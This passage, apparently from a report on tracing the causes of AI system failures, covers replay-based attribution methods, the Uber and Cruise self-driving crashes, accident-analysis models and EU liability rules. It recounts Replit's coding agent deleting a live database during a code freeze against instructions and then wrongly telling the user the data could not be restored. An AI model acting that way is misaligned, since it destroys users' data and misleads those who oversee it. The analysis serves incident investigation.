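Redrawing also fails to detect errors that a stage makes every time. If the interpreter always reads a certain doctor's "0.5" as "5", redrawing its step changes nothing, even though correcting the misreading would have saved the patient. To detect such an error, the investigator has to force the correct reading.

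Blaming a single step is misleading when two steps cause a failure together. For these cases, Shah's tool estimates each step's Shapley value by holding different groups of steps at their recorded actions and redrawing the rest. In a test with three steps, the run failed only if the first two both went wrong. The tool assigned 0.44 to the first step, 0.45 to the second and almost nothing to the third. The unrounded values added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

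That total implies that each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Redrawing the first step, and therefore also the second, has an effect of 0.91, and redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70. The single-step effects add up to far more than the total, and the point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

Shah validated both methods only on small artificial models with known causes. In one test, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the point-of-commitment rule identified it. These tests show that the calculations work as intended, but they don't measure how often the tool would identify the right step in a real agent's run.

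### Whether the restored state is the real one

Replay also assumes that the restored system is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on a benchmark in which tool calls fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restored system.

The five copies restored from each snapshot were byte-identical and always behaved the same as each other. But they behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed, and at 20 of the 24 when 20% failed.

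The cause was the random numbers that decided which calls failed. A program takes these numbers from a sequence fixed by a starting value, called the seed. By the time of the snapshot, the original run had used part of the sequence. The copies started again from the beginning, so they all got the same numbers, but not the ones the original run used next. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every restored run matched the original.

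An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the problem. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and every run earned the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would affect an agent run by a language model. The differences probably would sometimes affect one, since an agent may give up or try something else when a tool fails.

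In a second environment, restoring a saved database file at first had no effect, because the program kept using the version in its memory and reported no error.

Their proposed remedy is a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run that nobody has edited. The reference can be the original run, or one rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the start. The investigator has to set the required rate in advance. What must agree depends on the claim:

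- If the claim is about exactly what would have happened in this run, the continuations must match step for step, with the same random numbers.
- If the claim is about how often the system would have failed, restored and original states must lead to the same results at similar rates, within a margin set beforehand. This requires many runs from each.

The certificate is only a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet used one to explain an agent's failure. They report that none of the replay methods they examined provides one. Shah's tool measures how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions, but the paper does not report the rate.

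An exact match may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, and none of four comparisons produced the same answer. A model on a system they controlled repeated all 34 of its calls. The hosted test was very small, and they could not determine why the answers differed or rule out that the service had ignored the seed. But hosted models can vary even at temperature zero. Shah explains that one reason is that providers process requests in batches of varying size, which can slightly change the results of the calculations. Investigators may therefore have to compare rates instead when they test hosted models.

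### Testing a diagnosis

Replay can also test an existing diagnosis. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) both have a language model propose a correction and then check whether it turns failure into success. They differ in what they change and how much they actually run.

| | DoVer | CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The coordinating agent's plan, or its instruction to another agent | Any step before the final answer |
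| What follows the change | The real system continues, three times for each change | Real execution for programming tasks; a model's prediction for the others |
| When it blames the step | At least two of the three runs succeed | Any of up to three replacements succeeds |

DoVer first divides a failed run into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carried it out. A model selects a suspect step in each attempt and writes a correction. The method can confirm or refute a diagnosis. It refutes one if the agents followed the correction in at least two of three runs but made little or no further progress. Some results are inconclusive, mostly because the agents failed to follow the correction. The table gives the results for Magentic-One running on GPT-4o.

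| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easiest GAIA tasks | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The correction was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the correction was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent's browser tool could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

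A refutation shows only that the correction was not enough, because a second error may also have been sufficient to ruin the run.

CausalFlow produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs of programming tasks were confirmed by real execution. For the other 354, on maths problems and web research, a language model predicted that the corrected run would have succeeded. When the researchers checked samples of the web research repairs by hand, 86% to 91% of the clear cases were right, so the predictions are useful even though they weren't tested by execution.

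CausalFlow's rule of accepting any success also makes false findings more likely. Suppose a run would succeed 10% of the time if it were rerun from any step without a correction. Three tries would produce at least one success 27% of the time, so the method would flag about a quarter of the steps even if none was at fault. DoVer's requirement of two successes in three would reduce this to about 3%. Neither method compares its corrections with unedited reruns from the same step, so luck may account for some of their successes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses this by pairing each correction with a placebo at the same step.

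### Side effects and costs

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest kind of evidence for what a step contributed. They also list conditions that limit it, including hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services.

The refund agent illustrates the second of these, because replaying its run with the real payment tool would pay the customer again. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. A simulated tool needs more than a recording of the original responses, because after a correction the agent may request a record that it never looked up in the original run. The simulated tool then has to return what the real one would have returned.

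The same problem arises with people. Li and colleagues kept the users' messages exactly as recorded, so their results don't account for how users would have reacted to a different reply. In a hospital, for example, a pharmacist might have questioned an order if it had been worded differently.

Replay also has to be prepared in advance. The published Who&When logs contain the agents' messages but not the information needed to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step. Adding this ability to a second agent framework took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

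Recording the steps can affect how the system performs. CausalFlow requires agents to label each step and state which earlier steps it depends on. With this format, the agent solved 75.0% of a set of school maths problems on its first attempt, compared with 88.1% when the same model answered freely. Some of the failures under investigation may therefore have come from the format.

The computation needed grows quickly with the length of the run. Resampling each step of a 40-step run 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, takes about as much computation as 410 complete runs. If a judge model first narrows the search to five suspect steps, the investigator needs 100 continuations instead of 800.

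Some alternatives to a full rerun take fewer resources but answer narrower questions. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay only one decision. They edit the information given to the model, sample its next action several times and compare the results with samples from the unedited version. They stop there because a full rerun is resource-intensive and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The comparison shows whether the information affected the decision, but not whether a different decision would have prevented the failure.

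*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge possible repairs without re-running the system. The model starts from a user's complaint, drafts up to four repairs and judges whether each would have resolved the complaint. For the assembled teams in Who&When, this locates root causes 37% more often than the best rival method. Because the system isn't re-run, it can't issue a second refund, but the proposed repair also goes untested.

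### Who decides what the correct action was

Forcing a correct action requires someone to know what it is. DoVer and CausalFlow both show the correct answer to the model that writes the corrections. An investigator of a real accident may not have that answer. Showing it to the model is also risky, because the model might write a correction that gives the answer away instead of fixing the mistake.

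CausalFlow's instructions forbid the model from leaking the correct answer in its corrections, and Bonagiri and colleagues also tested it without giving the model the answer. The share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on hard web-search questions and from 65% to 59% on medical questions, but rose from 54% to 61% on programming tasks. The drop on web-search questions may have occurred because knowing the answer had helped the model find real mistakes, or because some corrections had leaked it.

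A failed run may also have more than one correction that would fix it. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those cases, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. A successful replay also does not prove that the original step was wrong, because sending an agent to a better website can make a run succeed even if its first choice was reasonable.

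An investigator could force the support agent to reject the refund, check whether the customer qualifies, or pass the case to a manager. Passing every case to a manager might prevent all improper refunds, much as immediate braking prevented every simulated collision blamed on a car's planner. Whether the agent was at fault for not passing this case on depends on which cases the company had told it to handle alone.

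Redrawing the step means no one has to choose a correct action, but someone still has to define a bad outcome. Shah leaves this to the tool's user and recommends a fixed rule over a judge model, whose errors would add noise to every comparison. A rule such as "no refund above $50 without approval" is easy to apply to hundreds of reruns, but it would also count a legitimate, unapproved $60 refund as a failure, and the tool would then search for the step that caused it.

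## What investigations of real accidents find

Investigators of real accidents have no labelled answer to check their findings against, and they cannot restore the world to its state before the harm. Two self-driving car crashes and one deleted database show how far it helps to divide an AI system's operation into interpretation, planning and execution.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

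| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
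| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

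The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber allowed. For such emergencies Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

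Removing the delay alone might have achieved little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit at 30 to 35 mph.

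By the three tests, the first fault was in interpretation, because the software wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going. At 1.2 seconds before impact, its prediction was accurate enough, since it put a bicycle directly in the car's path, but the plan was to wait. That was a planning fault, which Uber's engineers had built into the design. Execution appears to have been sound, since the NTSB found no relevant mechanical defect and the software reported no sensor failure.

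This verdict leaves out the operator, whose job was to intervene when the software failed. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

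It also leaves out the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. The braking system could detect pedestrians. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

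### The Board's verdict and the court's

The NTSB gave as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- its ineffective oversight of operators;
- its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works;
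- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB attributed the first three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. At the time, the company's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

This list omits the changing classifications and the braking delay, although a judge model reading the car's trace would probably have chosen one of them. The NTSB covered both in its detailed findings. It expected experimental software to make such errors, so it concentrated on what Uber had done to protect the public from them.

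The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

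The authorities believed that Vasquez was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers told the court that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable when it stopped putting a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Some scholars would call her position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system that they only partly control.

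### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

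Cruise (2024) published reviews by the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent traced the car's second movement to an error in how the software located the collision. The software located impacts using its tracking of nearby objects from the preceding moments. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the relevant laser scanners, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact.

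The software treated the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the car set off to find an acceptable place to stop.

The three tests clearly indicate a misunderstanding. The software misinterpreted both the collision and the lane. Pulling over was consistent with that interpretation, and the car carried out the maneuver until a wheel slipped against the pedestrian's body and triggered an early stop.

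Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but its explanation suggests that correcting either one would have kept the car where it was. If so, both were but-for causes, and the Shapley value would divide responsibility for the dragging equally between them. The distinction between a "root cause" and a "contributing factor" would then reflect the investigators' emphasis rather than the causal structure.

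*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the plan was also bad. The software had been tracking a pedestrian when another car hit her a few feet away, and it then lost track of her. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again, but it was already pulling over by the time they connected.

This objection shows a gap in the planning test, which checks whether a plan would fail even with accurate information. The decision to pull over passes because, with accurate information, the software would have chosen an emergency stop instead. But a good planner should also allow for errors in its information, especially when moving could crush someone and waiting would do little harm.

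Koopman and Exponent also disagree about the taxi's first impact with the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the other car hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. The software sent its command 0.25 seconds before the impact. The other car had hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so Exponent's first conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

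Still, she landed in the taxi's lane at about the 0.78-second mark, so software that waited until then would have had no time to process what its sensors detected. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between two standards of comparison, a human driver and a highly capable machine. Whether the software was at fault for the first impact depends partly on which standard it had to meet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A month after the crash, however, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Both findings can be true if Exponent meant that the software worked as designed and the recall addressed an unsafe design. Koopman calls such problems "functional insufficiencies".

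Neither published review explains why Cruise had allowed a car to drive on after a collision without consulting a person. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it studied what Cruise told regulators about the dragging and left the safety of the cars to engineers. It found "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude. Exponent's engineers excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from their review. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's report also contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions, although the company was one of the law firm's clients.

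### The coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Tom's Hardware quotes another answer, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

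These answers suggest bad planning, but they are weak evidence. The model wrote them after the deletion, in reply to Lemkin's questions, and a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of what led to the action. The known facts fit at least three explanations:

- The agent treated the live database as a test copy, which would be a failure of interpretation.
- It correctly identified the database and chose to delete the data anyway, which would be a failure of planning.
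- It planned a harmless change but issued a destructive command, which would be a failure of execution.

To choose between them, an investigator would need the commands, the outputs the agent received and the reasoning it recorded before it acted.

The agent's second error was a wrong answer about recovery, which could have made the data loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it. The agent told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he managed to recover it, Fortune (2025) reports. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quotes documentation that describes a rollback covering database changes.

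Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects the live data under all three explanations, provided the agent has no other way to reach it, so Replit could prevent a similar deletion without establishing which stage had failed.

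### Layers of defence

In James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, a system's defences are like slices of cheese with holes that open, close and move. Harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of people directly operating the system. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers introduce, sometimes years before the accident.

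In Tempe, the driver's long glance away from the road was an active failure and the braking delay was a latent condition. Uber had also removed two layers of defense, the Volvo's emergency braking and the second employee. The NTSB describes both as losses of "safety redundancy". In San Francisco, the remote staff could have been another layer, but the car moved before they could act. In Lemkin's case, no barrier separated the agent's development work from the live data.

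Layers of protection do not necessarily fail independently. Uber's braking delay relied on the operator paying attention, which was harder to do because the software usually worked. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system seldom fails. Improving the software could therefore make the operator less likely to catch its remaining failures.

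### Asking why the controls were inadequate

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is built around such interactions and treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator, sends commands to the level below, receives feedback, and acts on its own model of what is happening there. In STAMP, an accident occurs when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits.

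Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The investigator maps the controllers and their connections, then examines each controller's responsibilities, its actions, the information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or pressure to cut safeguards.

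The NTSB did not use CAST, but its evidence can fill in part of such an analysis.

| Inadequate control in Tempe | Why it seemed acceptable |
|---|---|
| The software delayed emergency braking | False alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres |
| Uber disabled the Volvo's braking | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| The operator stopped watching the road | She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode |
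| Uber used one operator per car | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and the change allowed more cars on the road |

The factors in the second column lead to different recommendations. Uber fixed the radar interference after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars. Its cameras could have revealed inattentive operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

CAST does not identify a single root cause, and critics object that it spreads blame across so many parties that nobody is held responsible for the harm. Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator can keep tracing the harm back from the operator to the manager, the regulator and the legislature. James Reason himself wrote in the 1990s that the search for distant causes might have gone too far.

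Leveson replies that looking for someone to blame gets in the way of learning how to prevent the next accident. The Tempe crash partly supports this, because replacing Vasquez would have put another person alone in the same car, with the same braking delay. After the crash, Uber restored the second employee, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, kept the Volvo's braking on and removed the delay. It also made the software keep an object's history when reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

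That simulation tested the new software as a whole, so it does not show which change mattered most. And no one can rerun a company's decisions to find out whether a better safety culture would have saved her. CAST is therefore better at finding things worth correcting than at measuring how much each contributed. A list of inadequate controls can also make accountability more specific by showing who was in charge of each control, though it can't show how much blame each of them deserves.

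### Judging with hindsight

Knowing that an accident happened makes it seem more foreseeable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only some participants judged the decision in advance, and 24% of them thought the city should pay. Others learned that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Asking people to consider how events could have turned out differently did not significantly reduce the effect.

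Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable". Hindsight may have influenced his wording, but records from before the crash support the claim. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators routinely encountered them. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber therefore knew about both dangers, although nobody could have predicted when and where a crash would happen.

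The Cruise case is less clear. Koopman lists several warning signs that the software failed to act on, including a pedestrian stopped in traffic and the visible collision in the next lane. Cruise staff called tracking her through that collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by checking how often a warning sign appears on trips that end safely. Pedestrians often pause in a neighbouring lane, and a car that braked hard every time could cause other crashes. Another car hitting a pedestrian a few feet away is rare and plainly dangerous, so the case for slowing down then is much stronger.

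A risky-looking command in an agent's trace may stand out only because the investigator knows that data was deleted, so they should also look at runs where the agent issued similar commands and nothing went wrong.

### What an agent incident report should record

Public records of AI incidents seldom contain enough detail to identify the stage that failed. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Its short AI-generated summary does not show which stage of the agent failed. An OECD framework from February 2025 proposes 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents in a common format, including the type of harm, the economic context and the AI model. Such a format helps people count and compare incidents, but explaining one requires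 more detail.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) deals specifically with agents. It sorts causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a planted instruction; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, it asks for three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, including the user's prompts and the agent's recorded reasoning;
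- documentation of the system, and access to it;
- information about the tools the agent used.

In the Replit case, the logs could show whether the agent had mentioned the freeze before deleting the data, and the tool records could show whether anything in its connection identified the database as live.

Because much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. In the Cruise case, Exponent examined the car's data frame by frame, but the public version of its report has whole pages blacked out, so outside engineers can't fully check its reasoning. Legal duties to report incidents may determine who receives such evidence, but they help little if the company hasn't kept it.

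The crashes suggest two more additions. One is a record of the controls around the agent, including who could stop it, which safeguards the company had removed and why, and what earlier warnings it had received. Without this record, an investigator of the Tempe crash would have known about the changing classifications but not about the unwatched recordings. The other is a saved copy of the state of the agent and its tools before each irreversible action, so that an investigator can replay the decision instead of asking the agent to explain it afterwards.

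## From the faulty stage to responsible people and companies

Suppose three companies supplied the medication assistant's interpreter, planner and executor, and a fourth combined these stages and sold the system to the hospital. The planner gives dose limits per kilogram and the executor returns weights in pounds, both as documented. The dose check multiplies the two numbers and allows more than twice the safe dose. An investigator who tests each supplier's stage against its own specification will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the fourth company combined the stages.

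Even when one stage is clearly at fault, its supplier may not be the one who should be held responsible for the harm. Responsibility also depends on decisions that a trace of the run doesn't record. The planner's supplier may have warned customers not to use the planner for children, the fourth company may have ignored the warning, and the hospital may have dropped the pharmacist's review to save money.

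### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued against blaming the person at the top, who may have known little, and against blaming the whole organization, which treats those who objected the same as those who pushed the decision through. He proposed judging each official separately, by whether their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

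The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and the manufacturer's weak response to early reports. Nissenbaum saw three barriers to accountability besides many hands: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

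One reply is that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because more people share it. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, and two people who could each have prevented an overdose may both be fully to blame. On this view, the involvement of many people makes the facts harder to establish but excuses nobody. Attribution helps establish the facts, because tracing an overdose to a wrong dose limit leads investigators to whoever chose the table of limits.

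Companies can also assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires this for systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one measure requires a model provider to allocate four jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code does not cover a hospital's medication assistant, but the approach would suit one. In the example of pounds and kilograms, three companies were each responsible for a stage, but possibly no particular person was responsible for the units that passed between them.

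### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what some machines do, because people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can sufficiently predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that nobody wrote, so its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

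Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting how it will turn out. A developer who knows that the interpreter misreads 1% of prescriptions cannot predict which patients will receive the wrong dose, but can foresee that some will unless another safeguard works.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard describes responsibility as a flexible practice that includes demanding an explanation, expressing blame and requiring someone to do better. People can direct some of these responses at developers and users, and he argues that they can direct some even at machines.

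Whether this removes the gap depends on what the injured patient wants. A company can explain the error, pay compensation and correct the software even if nobody behaved badly. But if the patient wants someone to deserve blame, correcting the software is a poor substitute. A carefully tested system could still fail in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which Matthias would call a gap and others would call an accident.

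Technical evidence can show that an alleged responsibility gap does not exist. If the developer's logs had shown a link between surname searches and wrong orders for months, the next wrong order was foreseeable. Evidence that investigators produce only after the accident is weaker, because a cause they find through replay may not have been visible beforehand.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest a failure to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but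 because of the automation they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take control in the middle of a crisis.

The nearest human sometimes does deserve much of the blame. The Tempe operator would have had time to prevent the crash if she had been watching the road. Elish's idea doesn't establish that such a person is innocent, but it is a reason to check whether they had the information, time and authority to intervene, and whether the company had designed a job that people can do reliably.

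Some attribution rules can create a crumple zone. People often review a system's work just before it takes effect, so a rule that assigns blame to the missed check or the last chance to prevent harm will often select a person. Suppose a pharmacist has ten seconds to review each order and approves an overdose. An investigator could give other pharmacists the same order under the same time pressure. If nine in ten approve it, replacing the pharmacist would do little, and the investigator should look at whoever set the pace.

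### Product liability in the EU

Product liability law avoids many of these disputes because liability does not depend on carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before then. National parliaments must turn the new directive into law by that date, and some are late. Austria had no government bill as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country passes that law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

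A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products and of its ability to keep learning. This standard differs from the technical definition of a fault, under which the dose check was not at fault for the overdose because it multiplied correctly. But if a company sold the check as a separate safety product, a court would have to consider that it failed to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

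The company that sells the assistant under its own name counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the product defective. However, the component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. The suppliers of the planner and the executor could use this defence if the fourth company had specified kilograms for one and pounds for the other.

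If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. A careless act by a third party, such as the pharmacist, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the patient's own fault may. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, so the dispute over which stage failed may continue after the patient has been paid. A small software supplier may be exempt from such a claim if the manufacturer agreed to this in their contract.

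The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove. A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

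- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the patient establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by using replay to show that the patient would have suffered the same injury without the defect.

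Technical attribution can supply evidence on each of the main legal questions, but a court also has to make judgements that no trace contains.

| Legal question | What attribution can contribute | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Was the product defective? | Which error occurred and how often it recurs | How much safety people are entitled to expect |
| Did the defect cause the damage? | How often the harm occurs with and without the error | Which causal test applies when two errors were each sufficient |
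| Is a component maker liable? | Whether its output was wrong for the input it received | Who was supposed to make the components compatible |
| How should the companies share the cost? | Shares under a stated rule, such as the Shapley value | Whether the law or their contract adopts that rule |

The directive still leaves a gap, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict this defence. The defence resembles Matthias's case of the unpredictable machine, but its test is stricter because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what this manufacturer knew.

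### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build, sell and use AI, but does not itself compensate victims. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or the safety functions of regulated products. In the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the fourth company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

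These roles can change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways another company can take on a provider's duties: putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk medical use could therefore become a provider.

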